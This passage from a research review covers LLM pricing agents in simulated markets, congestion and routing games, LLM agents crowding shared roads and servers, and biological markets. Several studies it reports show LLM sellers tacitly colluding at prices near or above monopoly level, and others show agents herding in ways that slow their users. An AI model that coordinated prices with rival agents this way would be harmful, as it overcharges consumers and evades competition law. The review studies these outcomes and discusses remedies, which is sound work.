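Fish and colleagues mostly paired identical agents. Keppo and colleagues studied sellers that differ, using a 32-billion-parameter open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. They told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient ones to use zero. They ran each set-up ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run, and ended a run early once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

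They measured every price against the two-seller Nash price of $1.47, but the same demand formula gives Nash prices of about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. The last column uses these figures.

| | Price | Above the two-seller Nash price | Above the Nash price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 10% |
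| One agent cannot see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| A large and a small model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% | 21% |
| An LLM agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% | 8% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The results for patience and data fit the theory. Two impatient agents settled at the Nash price. In a typical run where only one agent had its rival's price history, the agent without it stayed at about $1.60 and did not follow when the other agent raised its price. The other agent undercut it at $1.55.

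The effect of the number of sellers is less clear. Three sellers did better than two, and their price of $2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for a three-seller market, but it is also a round number that agents could easily converge on. Keppo and colleagues report that five sellers failed to collude. The five sellers' prices did not settle within 1,000 periods, but even the lowest price in the last period was on average 15% above what five competing sellers would charge.

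Keppo and colleagues' own test of a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, weakens their claim that collusion is fragile. Two patient agents charged $2.31. The price fell to $2.00 when the agents were unequally patient and to $2.09 when they had unequal data, but both prices were still above the monopoly price. Two impatient agents lowered the price to $1.05, far below the Nash price and barely above cost. In some experimental marketplaces, described in a later section, AI sellers undercut one another into bankruptcy.

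### Why most standard learning rules end up competing

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared LLM agents with standard learning programs in a market where two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Each unit costs $0.10, customers pay up to $0.36, and sellers choose from 21 possible prices. The three lowest, from $0.10 to $0.126, are the Nash equilibrium prices.

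Many of the standard programs aim for low regret, which is the extra profit a seller could have made against the prices its rival actually charged. There are two versions:

- External regret compares the seller's total profit with the total from the best single price, charged in every period. If the seller charged pₜ and the rival rₜ in period t, and π is the seller's profit, it is the largest value of Σπ(p, rₜ) − Σπ(pₜ, rₜ) over all fixed prices p.
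- Swap regret lets the seller replace each price it used with a different one, every time it used it. It is the largest value of Σπ(f(pₜ), rₜ) − Σπ(pₜ, rₜ) over all replacement rules f.

Suppose two customers each buy one unit per period and will pay up to $6 for it. If the two sellers charge the same price, each gets one customer. Prices are in whole dollars, and production costs nothing.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
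|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price both sellers charge | $1 | $3 | $6 | |
| Each seller's profit | $1 | $3 | $6 | $10 |
| Profit from always charging $5 | $0 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Profit from replacing $3 with $2 and $6 with $5 | $1 | $4 | $10 | $15 |

The best single price, $5, would have earned the seller no more than it already made, so the seller's external regret is zero. Its swap regret is $5. Two sellers could repeat this pattern forever without external regret, at an average price well above the competitive level.

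A seller without swap regret would have learned that undercutting $6 is profitable. Sellers whose average swap regret shrinks to zero approach a correlated equilibrium, in which their choices look as if a shared signal coordinated them. Maiti, Liu and colleagues proved in 2026 that in every such equilibrium of a winner-takes-all market, each seller's profit is at most the margin of one price step. These sellers' prices therefore have to end up close to cost.

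Bichler and colleagues ran seven standard learning algorithms in every possible pairing for ten million periods. Only some of the algorithms guarantee low swap regret, but most pairings reached competitive prices, including 20 of the 21 without a method called UCB. UCB favours prices that have earned well so far or that it has rarely tried, and two UCB programs together stayed near the highest price. One likely reason is that identical programs of this kind can change their prices in the same way at the same time, so neither gets data on what undercutting would earn.

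Convergence was often slow. Pairs of programs that used each other's prices to work out what every other price would have earned settled within 10,000 periods, but pairs that learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000. A shop that changed its price once an hour would take 68 years to go through that many periods, so the reassuring result may matter little in practice.

### What an LLM agent sees

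LLM agents adapt much faster than standard learning algorithms. Bichler and colleagues set one version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each of four standard learners for 2,000 periods, and it took 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit, mostly by undercutting learners that were still experimenting at high prices. A seller therefore has a reason to adopt an LLM agent even if prices stay low. However, LLM agents do not always have the advantage. One fast learner that used its rival's prices took 71% of the combined profit against a different version of the agent.

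When both sellers used the same model, the outcome depended on how they had connected it to the market:

| | First set-up | Second set-up |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Every recent period, including the rival's prices | A summary of its own sales and profits at each price |
| What it returns | One price | Probabilities for each of the 21 prices |
| How often it decides | Every period | Every 25 or 50 periods |
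| Share of surplus left to consumers | 15% | 95% |

Bichler and colleagues changed the features separately to find out which difference mattered, using the gentler market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Asking the agents for probabilities instead of one price left prices at about the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices, or summarising the history, roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the Nash price, and doing both narrowed it further. Agents that saw the rival's prices wrote about the rival in nearly all their notes, while agents that saw only a summary of their own results wrote mostly about which prices had led to sales.

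An agent that knows only its own results can still end up charging high prices if its rival does so first. In one run, an agent that saw everything kept returning to a high price, and an agent that could not see its rival's prices discovered from its own sales that it could charge almost as much. Prices averaged about $0.26 in that run, compared with $0.356, just under the maximum, when both agents could see prices. These are single runs, so they show what can happen but not how often.

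### Who leads and who profits

Real competitors are likely to buy pricing tools built on different models. Lee tested mixes of four cheap models in a four-seller version of the standard market, with the models' reasoning at or near its lowest setting. Lee ran each mix 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The Nash price in this market is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

| Four sellers | Average price | Profit gain, as a share of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit | Runs that settled |
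|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| All Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| All DeepSeek Flash | $1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| All GPT-5 nano | $2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% | 5 |

GPT-5 nano's figure is negative because its sellers drifted to prices so high that customers left, not because they competed. This hurt buyers and sellers alike, so low profit is poor evidence of a healthy market.

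Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. On average, profit gains were only slightly lower in mixed markets than in markets where every agent used the same model, and the difference could easily be chance. Which models were in the market mattered more. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00 and every Claude agent at $2.50, both well above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods before both models nearly stopped adjusting them. Prices tended to settle at a higher level in markets with Gemini.

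Gemini gained less from this than its partners did. In the market with DeepSeek, the Gemini agents charged $1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents charged $1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 87%, compared with 59% for Gemini. Lee points out that a regulator looking for the firm that raised the price would find one that gained relatively little, while the firm that gained most may only have followed the increase.

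### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

DeepSeek could keep its advantage because Gemini rarely responded. After the first 30 periods, when a rival undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude agent did so only 18% of the time. Any threat of punishment supporting these prices was therefore weak.

Tran and Yu tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the rival's next prices in the two versions. For example, if both sellers charge $1.81 and one drops to $1.63, a rival that matches the cut charges $1.63 in the next period of the copy but still $1.81 in the original. Some response is normal even without punishment, because a seller in this market that only maximises its current profit lowers its own price by 29% to 44% of the other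 seller's cut.

Tran and Yu tested nine LLM set-ups that they prompted but did not train. Only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, but its prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of eight sessions. Other models wrote about price wars but never started one. Most of the high prices came from rules that did not depend on the rival, such as anchoring on round numbers or on the units of the currency.

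This casts doubt on part of Fish and colleagues' evidence. They found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, as it would if agents rewarded and punished each other. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent told to consider only the current period, and such an agent has no reason to punish anyone. The experiment with replaced notes still shows that worry about price wars raises prices, but it doesn't show that agents actually punish each other, because an agent can fear a punishment that its rival would never carry out.

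Training can produce agents that respond to a rival's price cuts or agents that don't. Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that copied the model's last price. It learned to keep its price high but not to respond to cuts. When trained instead against a rival that kept undercutting, it learned to match the cuts. When each trained model met a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit. A seller that cut its price by 10% gained in the first pair and lost money in the second, although the second result held in only four of nine training runs.

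Customers pay the same in both cases, but the right remedy may depend on which one applies. A new seller that undercuts the others can make money and may bring prices down if nobody would punish the cut, but it may not find entry worthwhile if the incumbents would retaliate. Researchers know the competitive price in these experiments because they wrote the demand formula. Struski and colleagues' double auctions, discussed earlier, had no comparable baseline, and most real markets don't have one either.

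### Instructions, penalties and new competitors

Telling agents not to collude is the simplest remedy, but the evidence on it conflicts. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini such an instruction, the price charged by two patient agents fell from $2.31 to $1.04. Garra's warning reduced prices but left some above the Nash level. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues found that a written ban did not reliably improve outcomes. Their agents chose quantities instead of prices, and colluded by dividing the products between them. The effect evidently depends on the model, the wording and the market. Firms that profit from high prices also have little reason to add the instruction, and regulators would struggle to check whether they had.

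Penalties worked more consistently. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried a public list of rules and sanctions, using one program to look for signs of collusion in market results and another to apply the sanctions. The agents still chose their own quantities. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs of each arrangement. Garra deducted expected damages from sellers' profits, which brought prices close to the Nash level. This followed a model by Joseph Harrington in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower a cartel's long-run price but a fixed fine does not. Both schemes assume an authority that can recognise collusion, which is easier in a simulation than in a real market.

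Garra's strongest remedy was adding a seller that priced at random, which pushed prices below even the Nash level for a market with such an entrant. That fits the finding that few LLM agents punish price cuts, although a firm that priced at random probably wouldn't survive long. Keppo and colleagues suggest encouraging competitors to use different kinds of algorithm. Their pairing of an LLM agent with a Q-learning program supports this, but Lee's results suggest that buying from different LLM providers is not enough.

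### RealPage and platform rules

A more direct approach is to restrict the data the algorithms can use. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage over its software, which recommends rents to American landlords. According to Keppo and colleagues, the RealPage settlement targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing algorithms. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss the general concern, known as hub and spoke, that competitors who share a software supplier may coordinate through it without dealing with each other.

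They see support for the settlement in their own experiment, where taking away one agent's access to its rival's past prices reduced the overcharge from 22% to 7%. The support is indirect, because the case concerned private data that many landlords supplied to one company. With GPT-5-mini, the same restriction left prices above the monopoly level. Rental data can also reveal what tenants are willing to pay, and Keppo and colleagues note that restricting firms' use of customer data sometimes harms customers, because firms may compete harder when they have it.

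Online marketplaces have further options because they set the market rules. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest showed in 2023 that a platform can undermine collusion between Q-learning sellers by steering customers towards those with lower prices. This raises the reward for undercutting (D in the patience condition), which makes the high price harder to sustain. Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms could also give pricing agents delayed or summarised market data. In the standard market, high prices reduced total surplus by 12.9% when agents saw everything and by 0.8% with the full second set-up, which also changed how and how often agents set prices. But a platform can control only the data it supplies, and sellers can still collect rivals' publicly displayed prices by visiting their pages.

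## Drivers and computers choosing among congested resources

Roads and shared computers rarely have a price that rises with demand. Crowding has a similar effect, because a road or server slows down as more agents choose it, which discourages others. But drivers ignore the delay they add for everyone else, which is an externality, so traffic may settle into a pattern that wastes time. It may also never settle, especially when agents react to old information.

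### What a settled pattern costs

The standard example goes back to Pigou. Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide one always takes an hour, and the narrow one takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Even with every driver on it, the narrow road takes no longer than the wide one, so nobody has a reason to avoid it. At the Nash equilibrium, everyone uses the narrow road and the trip takes an hour.

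If only a fraction x did so, the average time would be x·x + (1 − x)·1, which reaches its minimum of ¾ of an hour at x = ½. Half the drivers would take 30 minutes and the rest would still take an hour, so nobody would be worse off. But any driver on the wide road could save nearly half an hour by switching, so the better split does not last unless someone enforces it.

The price of anarchy is the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the lowest total a central planner could achieve for the same trips. Christos Papadimitriou named it in 2001, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019). Here the ratio is 1 ÷ ¾, or 4/3. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) credits Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos, among others, with proving that 4/3 is the worst possible value when delays are linear, meaning that each road takes a fixed time plus an amount proportional to its traffic.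 The bound holds for networks of any size or shape.

Suppose each road's travel time rises linearly with traffic, so that it is ax + b at the equilibrium traffic x and ay + b after a planner changes the traffic to y. Every driver was already on the quickest route at equilibrium, so rerouting would save nothing if travel times stayed the same. Any saving comes from roads that speed up because they lose traffic. On each road this saving is a(x − y)y, which is at most ax²/4 and so at most a quarter of the total time drivers spent there at equilibrium. The planner can therefore cut total travel time by at most a quarter, which means the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the planner's.

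Total delay can be further from optimal if delays rise more steeply. The formulas in *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) give a worst-case ratio of equilibrium to optimal total delay of about 1.63 for quadratic delays and 1.90 for cubic ones. The ratio is about 2.15 for the fourth-power curves that traffic engineers commonly use.

A new road can make everyone slower, as the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968. Suppose drivers can take a northern or a southern route. The northern route starts with a narrow road that takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, and ends with a wide road that always takes an hour. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers split equally between the routes, and each trip takes ½ + 1 = 1½ hours.

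Now the city builds an instant link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. The first driver to use both narrow roads takes ½ + ½ = 1 hour, so others follow. Once everyone does so, each narrow road takes an hour and the trip takes 2 hours. No driver can save time by switching routes alone, since each wide road also takes an hour. Closing the link would save everyone 30 minutes. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) cites reports of the paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul.

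### Real cities and congestion charges

Nobody can observe the best possible assignment of drivers to roads, so estimates for real cities need a substitute for it. In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), students' car trips in Singapore took 1.40 times as long as Google's directions service gave for heavy traffic and 1.94 times as long as it gave for light traffic. These figures are the study's lower and upper limits on the price of anarchy. The upper limit is surely too high, because no planner could put everyone on an empty road.

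The ratio also depends on how many people drive. In Pigou's example, half as many drivers would all take the narrow road at 30 minutes each, which is also the best assignment, so the ratio is 1. With twice the original number of drivers it is 1.14, and with ten times the original number it is 1.03. Studies of Boston, London and New York similarly found that the ratio was 1 in light traffic, higher in moderate traffic, and close to 1 again in heavy traffic. But *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) constructs a three-road network in which the ratio stays above 1 at every level of traffic. A ratio near 1 in heavy traffic means that no one could route the same cars much better, though they may still be moving very slowly.

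Pigou's remedy for smoke also works for traffic. Suppose the narrow road carries a toll worth half an hour of a driver's time. Drivers then use it until x + ½ = 1, which gives the best split. The toll equals the delay that one more driver causes the others at that point. Each driver still gives up the equivalent of an hour, in time alone or in time and toll together, so the whole saving becomes toll revenue. Drivers gain only if the city spends that revenue on something they value.

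New York began charging vehicles to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025. Car drivers pay $9 for each day they enter during peak hours, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Impact of New York City’s Congestion Pricing Program*. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues used Google Maps data to estimate the effects. Speeds inside the zone rose by 11%, with little effect on air quality, consumer spending or foot traffic. Traffic outside the zone also sped up, mostly on roads leading into it, so many drivers who paid nothing saved time. In *Congestion Pricing and Emergency Medical Service Response*, Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) found that ambulance travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5–6%.

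These results show that a city can improve traffic by setting one price, without telling anyone which road to take. They do not measure the price of anarchy, because that assumes a fixed number of trips and a charge can also lead some people not to drive.

### When agents move one at a time

There is a strong reason to expect drivers to reach an equilibrium. According to *The Coordination Gap* (2026), Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that games of this kind have a potential function, a single number that is lowest at an equilibrium. It is the sum, over all roads, of the times the road would take with one driver, two drivers and so on, up to its current number.

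Suppose each driver on a road adds 10 minutes to the travel time of everyone on it, and four drivers are all on road A while an identical road B is empty. The potential is 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100. If one driver moves to B, their time falls from 40 minutes to 10, and the potential also falls by 30, to 70. If a second driver moves, their time falls from 30 minutes to 20, and the potential falls to 60. Nobody can then gain by moving. A driver's saving always equals the fall in the potential, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the drivers between the roads. Therefore, if drivers switch one at a time and only when they gain, they must eventually stop.

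But if all four drivers notice that road B is empty and switch to it together, road B takes 40 minutes and road A is empty. They can then all switch back, and the cycle can repeat forever.

### Choosing on late information

Crowding is a form of negative feedback, which steadied prices in the forecasting experiments described earlier. Delay can turn it into a source of swings. Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg showed this in 1988 in a model of what they called computational ecologies, networks of programs that choose among shared resources with no one in charge. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, give the equations for two resources and a large number of agents:

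df/dt = −α[f(t) − ρ(f(t − τ))]

ρ(f) = ½{1 + erf[(G₁(f) − G₂(1 − f))/(2σ)]}

- f is the share of agents using resource 1.
- α is the rate at which agents reconsider, so that each keeps a choice for an average time of 1/α.
- ρ is the probability that an agent who reconsiders picks resource 1.
- G₁ and G₂ are the payoffs from the two resources, which depend on how many agents use each.
- σ is the size of the typical error in an agent's estimate of a payoff.
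- τ is the age of the agents' information.

The function erf rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so an agent is equally likely to pick either resource when the two look equally good, and almost certain to pick one that looks much better.

In Youssefmir and Huberman's main example, α = 1 and σ = 0.25. The payoff from resource 1 is 4 + 7f − 5.333f², where f is the share of agents using it. This payoff rises until about two-thirds of the agents use the resource, then falls. The payoff from resource 2 is 7 minus three times the share of agents using it. The two payoffs are equal when 75% of agents use resource 1, but errors in the agents' estimates shift the equilibrium to about 70%.

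Near that point, a small deviation grows or shrinks like e^(λt), where λ + α = αρ′e^(−λτ) and ρ′ is the slope of ρ. With these numbers ρ′ is about −3.4, so if the reported share of agents on resource 1 rises by one percentage point, the probability of choosing it falls by 3.4 points. This strong reaction brings the system back to rest quickly when information is fresh, but when information is late, agents keep leaving after enough have left. The equation gives a stability limit at a delay of about 0.57, a little over half the average time an agent keeps a choice. Beyond this limit, deviations grow into lasting oscillations, and at a delay of 5, usage is chaotic.

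A simplified version shows how far agents can overshoot. Suppose everyone chooses again at the same moment, using the payoffs from the previous round:

| Share on resource 1 | Payoff from resource 1 | Payoff from resource 2 | Share who choose resource 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.2 | 5.5 | 97% |
| 97% | 5.8 | 6.9 | almost none |
| Almost none | 4.0 | 4.0 | 50% |

The agents repeat these three rounds and earn about 5.2 on average, compared with 6.2 at the resting point.

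Jeffrey Kephart, Hogg and Huberman simulated the agents individually in 1989 and found that the equation predicted their behaviour well, according to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013). When agents had similar aims and outdated information, the oscillations left all of them worse off.

The harm from delayed information depends on how crowding affects the resource. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008), in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, simulated 20 agents choosing between two servers. When each server kept a queue, information 100 time units old raised the average time to finish a job from 160 units to only 167, because a server with a backlog keeps working while agents crowd onto the other. When each server instead offered 15 places of decreasing quality, the same delay cut average quality from 9.6 to 7.6.

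### Rewarding whatever works

Hogg and Huberman's *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991) describes a remedy that needs no central control. Agents may use different strategies for interpreting past information, and from time to time each one switches to a strategy that is doing well. The probability that an agent adopts a given strategy equals the share of the total payoff that the strategy's current users earn.

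Youssefmir and Huberman consider 100 strategies that differ only in how old their information is, from 5 to 45 time units. At the start, 99% of agents use the freshest information, and resource usage is chaotic. As agents switch strategies, they come to use information of many different ages, and the oscillations in usage die out.

Klein and colleagues explain that older information can help because, when usage rises and falls regularly, figures from exactly one cycle ago are a good guide to the present. Agents who use these figures pick the emptier resource and earn more, so others copy them, and these choices shrink the swings in usage. More generally, when agents react to information from different times, their reactions partly cancel. In the example above, if a little over 35% of agents had fresh information, small deviations would die out however late everyone else's information was.

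However, this stability does not last. Once usage settles, every strategy earns the same, so payoffs no longer keep the mix of strategies from changing. In simulations with 5,000 agents, the mix drifted at random until it no longer kept usage stable. A burst of oscillation followed, which made some strategies profitable again and restored the balance. When agents switched strategies more often, bursts were more frequent but shorter.

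Wong, Lim and Gao, in *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, found a similar benefit when agents start with different preferences. They studied a version of the minority game, in which agents repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win.

Nobody can count on such variety when each agent has a different owner. Klein and colleagues therefore made the servers refuse requests at random instead, more often the busier they were. This restored quality to 9.6 in the second simulation, but servers refused about two-thirds of requests and completed roughly 10% fewer jobs. These drawbacks were smaller when servers refused requests only after detecting oscillations. *Efficiency through disinformation* considers servers that misreport their load, which also dampens swings but makes agents slower to adapt to real changes.

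### LLM agents on two roads

Many people may soon delegate such choices to copies of a few language models, which could react to the same news in the same way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choosing between two identical roads. A road took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on it. An even split takes 60 minutes, and drivers who each toss a coin average 60.8, so very little skill is necessary. Each agent saw its own last five trips, and some groups also received a daily report:

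| Daily report | Average time | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost everyone changes roads every day |
| Both roads' times from the day before | 71 minutes | Smaller swings |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 minutes | Close to an even split |
| The same, with a warning that others may switch to it | 95 minutes | About 96% stay on one road |

In one run without a report, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 on the faster one. All 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, putting 48 on the same road. With the warning, agents avoided the empty road for 100 rounds because they expected others to take it. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut their trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, so this was not a Nash equilibrium.

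The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini did better when it reasoned before choosing, averaging 70 to 75 minutes with the warning. But GPT-6 Luna agents, with default reasoning, crowded onto one road even without the warning. All agents had instructions to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess each other.

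Twelve groups of 20 people played the same game and averaged about 62 minutes, with or without the warning. Some players usually took the road that had been less crowded, others usually avoided it, and most kept the same habit throughout. This fits older experiments in which people decided whether to enter a market of limited size. The number of entrants came close to capacity, although individual choices were hard to predict.

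In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' trips averaged 80. People who hand such choices to an agent could therefore do worse than those who choose for themselves.

LLM agents can also settle into an equilibrium. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 simulated commuters all took the same road on the first day. Some then switched while others stuck with their usual road, and within 20 days both roads took equally long. Reluctance to switch helps for the same reason that a low rate of reconsidering does in Huberman and Hogg's model.

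### LLM agents on two servers

The same three researchers studied computing jobs in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). Sixteen agents each had one job to finish. Server A could take six jobs per round, and server B could take two. In all 12 groups of GPT-6 Luna agents that could see the previous round's requests, all 16 agents first chose A. The ten that A turned away then all chose B, and the remaining eight all went back to A. When agents could not see each other's requests, most tried A again and the jobs finished sooner.

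In another test, server A had failed and recovered, but a late status report still listed it as unavailable. Nine agents had one round left, and all saw a record that A had just completed a job. Servers A and B could complete eight jobs between them. Copies of four of the five models sent all or nearly all their requests to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents favoured B and completed 4.9 on average. If each agent had chosen A with probability 0.74, the average would have been 7.4. An agent that expected the others to choose A would have done better to choose B, where its request was certain to succeed.

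The record was correct and the agents were right to believe it. They failed because nothing told them apart. Ezaki and his co-authors then added a number to each agent's prompt, without explaining what it was for:

| Jobs completed, out of a possible eight | No number | Same number for all nine agents | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
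| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

The last two columns used the same numbers, grouped differently, and the share of requests that went to A hardly changed. The gain for the first two models therefore came entirely from the differences within each group. The number had little effect on the other two models' choices. Crowding was also harmless when there was enough time or when server A could handle all the jobs alone.

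### When a better model stops being an advantage

If agents lose by resembling each other, a good model may lose value as more competitors adopt it. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested this in the minority game with 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Winners gained a point and losers lost one.

Suppose the weaker agents lean towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability q. The stronger agents win only while they are too few to make their own side the crowded one. In a large population this requires their share to stay below

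f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1).

The measured values, ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, give a threshold of 14%, but the sample is small and the threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 25%. A single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent scored 0.11 points per round more than the others. With two or three, the advantage disappeared, and six scored 0.33 points per round less than the weaker agents. Each mix was run at most three times, so the larger deficit with six agents is much better supported than the small advantage with one. The deficit also doesn't require the stronger agents to predict the others well, because six agents that tend to agree form a majority of the 11 whichever side they pick. Giving all agents private random numbers did not restore the advantage, since few choices followed the numbers.

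### What kind of variety helps

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices among the pricing agents in the previous section, and one experiment suggests it can make congestion worse. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents running small, old language models repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. Varied models that learned from experience almost never overloaded the resource when it had room for more than about half the agents, but with less room they overloaded it more often than a baseline of identical agents did. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging points should give every car the same cheap software.

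The baseline makes this advice less surprising. Each of its agents tossed its own biased coin instead of using a language model's forecast, with the odds set to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents. The agents were therefore identical in design but acted independently. Identical agents that learned from experience did worst when capacity was scarce. Independent choices seem to matter more than different models, though the coin-tossers also had an advantage over the other agents, because Johnson had set their odds using both the capacity and the number of competitors.

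## Trade and competition among plants, fungi and fish

Nobody designed the trade of sugar for phosphorus between a plant's roots and a fungus, so it is a cleaner test of whether good order can arise without a planner than the exchanges, roads and pricing programs of the earlier sections, which people designed even where they left the outcome open. Biologists use words like "trade", "choose" and "reward" for behaviour that natural selection has favoured, without implying thought.

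### Partners that compete for a place

Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological markets*, asked how cooperating pairs of animals form. Most early models of cooperation took the pair as given and were built to explain what stops one animal from cheating the other. In a biological market, two classes of trader each have something the other lacks, and members of at least one class choose partners by comparing offers.

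They illustrated the idea with an imaginary snake and an imaginary bird. The snake guards a nest in the desert, where the bird lays its own eggs and shades the snake's eggs with its tail. The snake raises two young without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. A bird with a nest can raise six young, but growing a short tail reduces that by one and growing a long tail reduces it by three. If only one bird applies, the snake does better to accept it whatever its tail length, so the bird grows a short tail.

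With two birds and one nest, the snake can pick the longer tail. If the tails match, each bird has an even chance of the place, and a rejected bird still bears the cost of its tail:

| | Bird 2 grows a short tail | Bird 2 grows a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Bird 1 grows a short tail | 2 and 2 | −1 and 3 |
| Bird 1 grows a long tail | 3 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

Each bird does better with a long tail whatever the other does, so both grow one, and the snake raises six young instead of four. The birds are like the two firms that undercut each other in the opening section, and the snake is like their customers. However, the total for all three animals falls from eight to six, because the long tail also burdens the losing bird. Adding the snake's young to the birds' is crude, but the example shows that competition for partners can benefit the chooser without raising the total.

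Real animals show similar effects of supply and demand. Male scorpionflies offer females a dead insect before mating, and females refuse small ones when many males are offering but accept anything when few are. Some butterfly caterpillars feed ants a sugary fluid in return for protection. A caterpillar kept alone produced more fluid when two ants attended it instead of one, and less when there were many.

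Noë and Hammerstein set strict limits on when the idea applies. A market cannot work if traders can take the goods by force or drive their rivals away, and supply and demand matter much less when comparing offers takes a lot of time or energy. Ants that tend aphids for their sugar could eat them instead, and spare them only because the aphids are worth more alive. In 1954 the entomologist Michael Way gave such ants a better source of sugar, and they began to eat the aphids.

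### Cleaner fish and clients that can leave

Cleaner wrasse live at fixed spots on a reef and eat parasites off larger fish. Some of these clients range widely enough to reach several cleaners, and they usually leave for good if a cleaner ignores them. Others have only one cleaner within reach, so they queue or come back later.

In *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force*, Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter tested whether this difference affects service. They replaced the clients with plastic plates that carried equal amounts of food. They removed one kind of plate if the cleaner did not attend to it first, and left the other kind available. The cleaners soon learned to attend first to the plate that would otherwise be removed.

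The pair later found that cleaners will also eat food they like less if eating their favourite makes the plate disappear. This matters on a reef because cleaners prefer healthy mucus to parasites, and biting it off harms the client. But a client's departure penalises the cleaner only if the cleaner cannot replace it at once, so the penalty is weaker where clients are plentiful. The threat of leaving is also weak when the client has nowhere else to go. The outcome is orderly, but it favours the fish that have alternatives.

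### Roots and fungi that reward better partners

Most land plants have fungi living in their roots, an association called mycorrhiza. In arbuscular mycorrhiza, the most common kind, the fungus can supply nearly all the phosphorus a plant needs and about a fifth of its nitrogen, and it receives roughly 6% of the carbon the plant captures from the air. A plant usually hosts several fungi, and one fungus can join several plants, so both have alternative partners.

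Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues (2011), in *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis*, tested whether plants and fungi each favour better partners. They grew barrel clover with three closely related fungi, one of which was known to pass on more phosphorus than the other two. The threads of different fungi tangle together on a root, so the researchers could not simply weigh what each received. MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi* explains that they instead gave the plants carbon dioxide made with carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon, and measured how much of it reached each species' RNA. The fungus that passed on more phosphorus had received more carbon.

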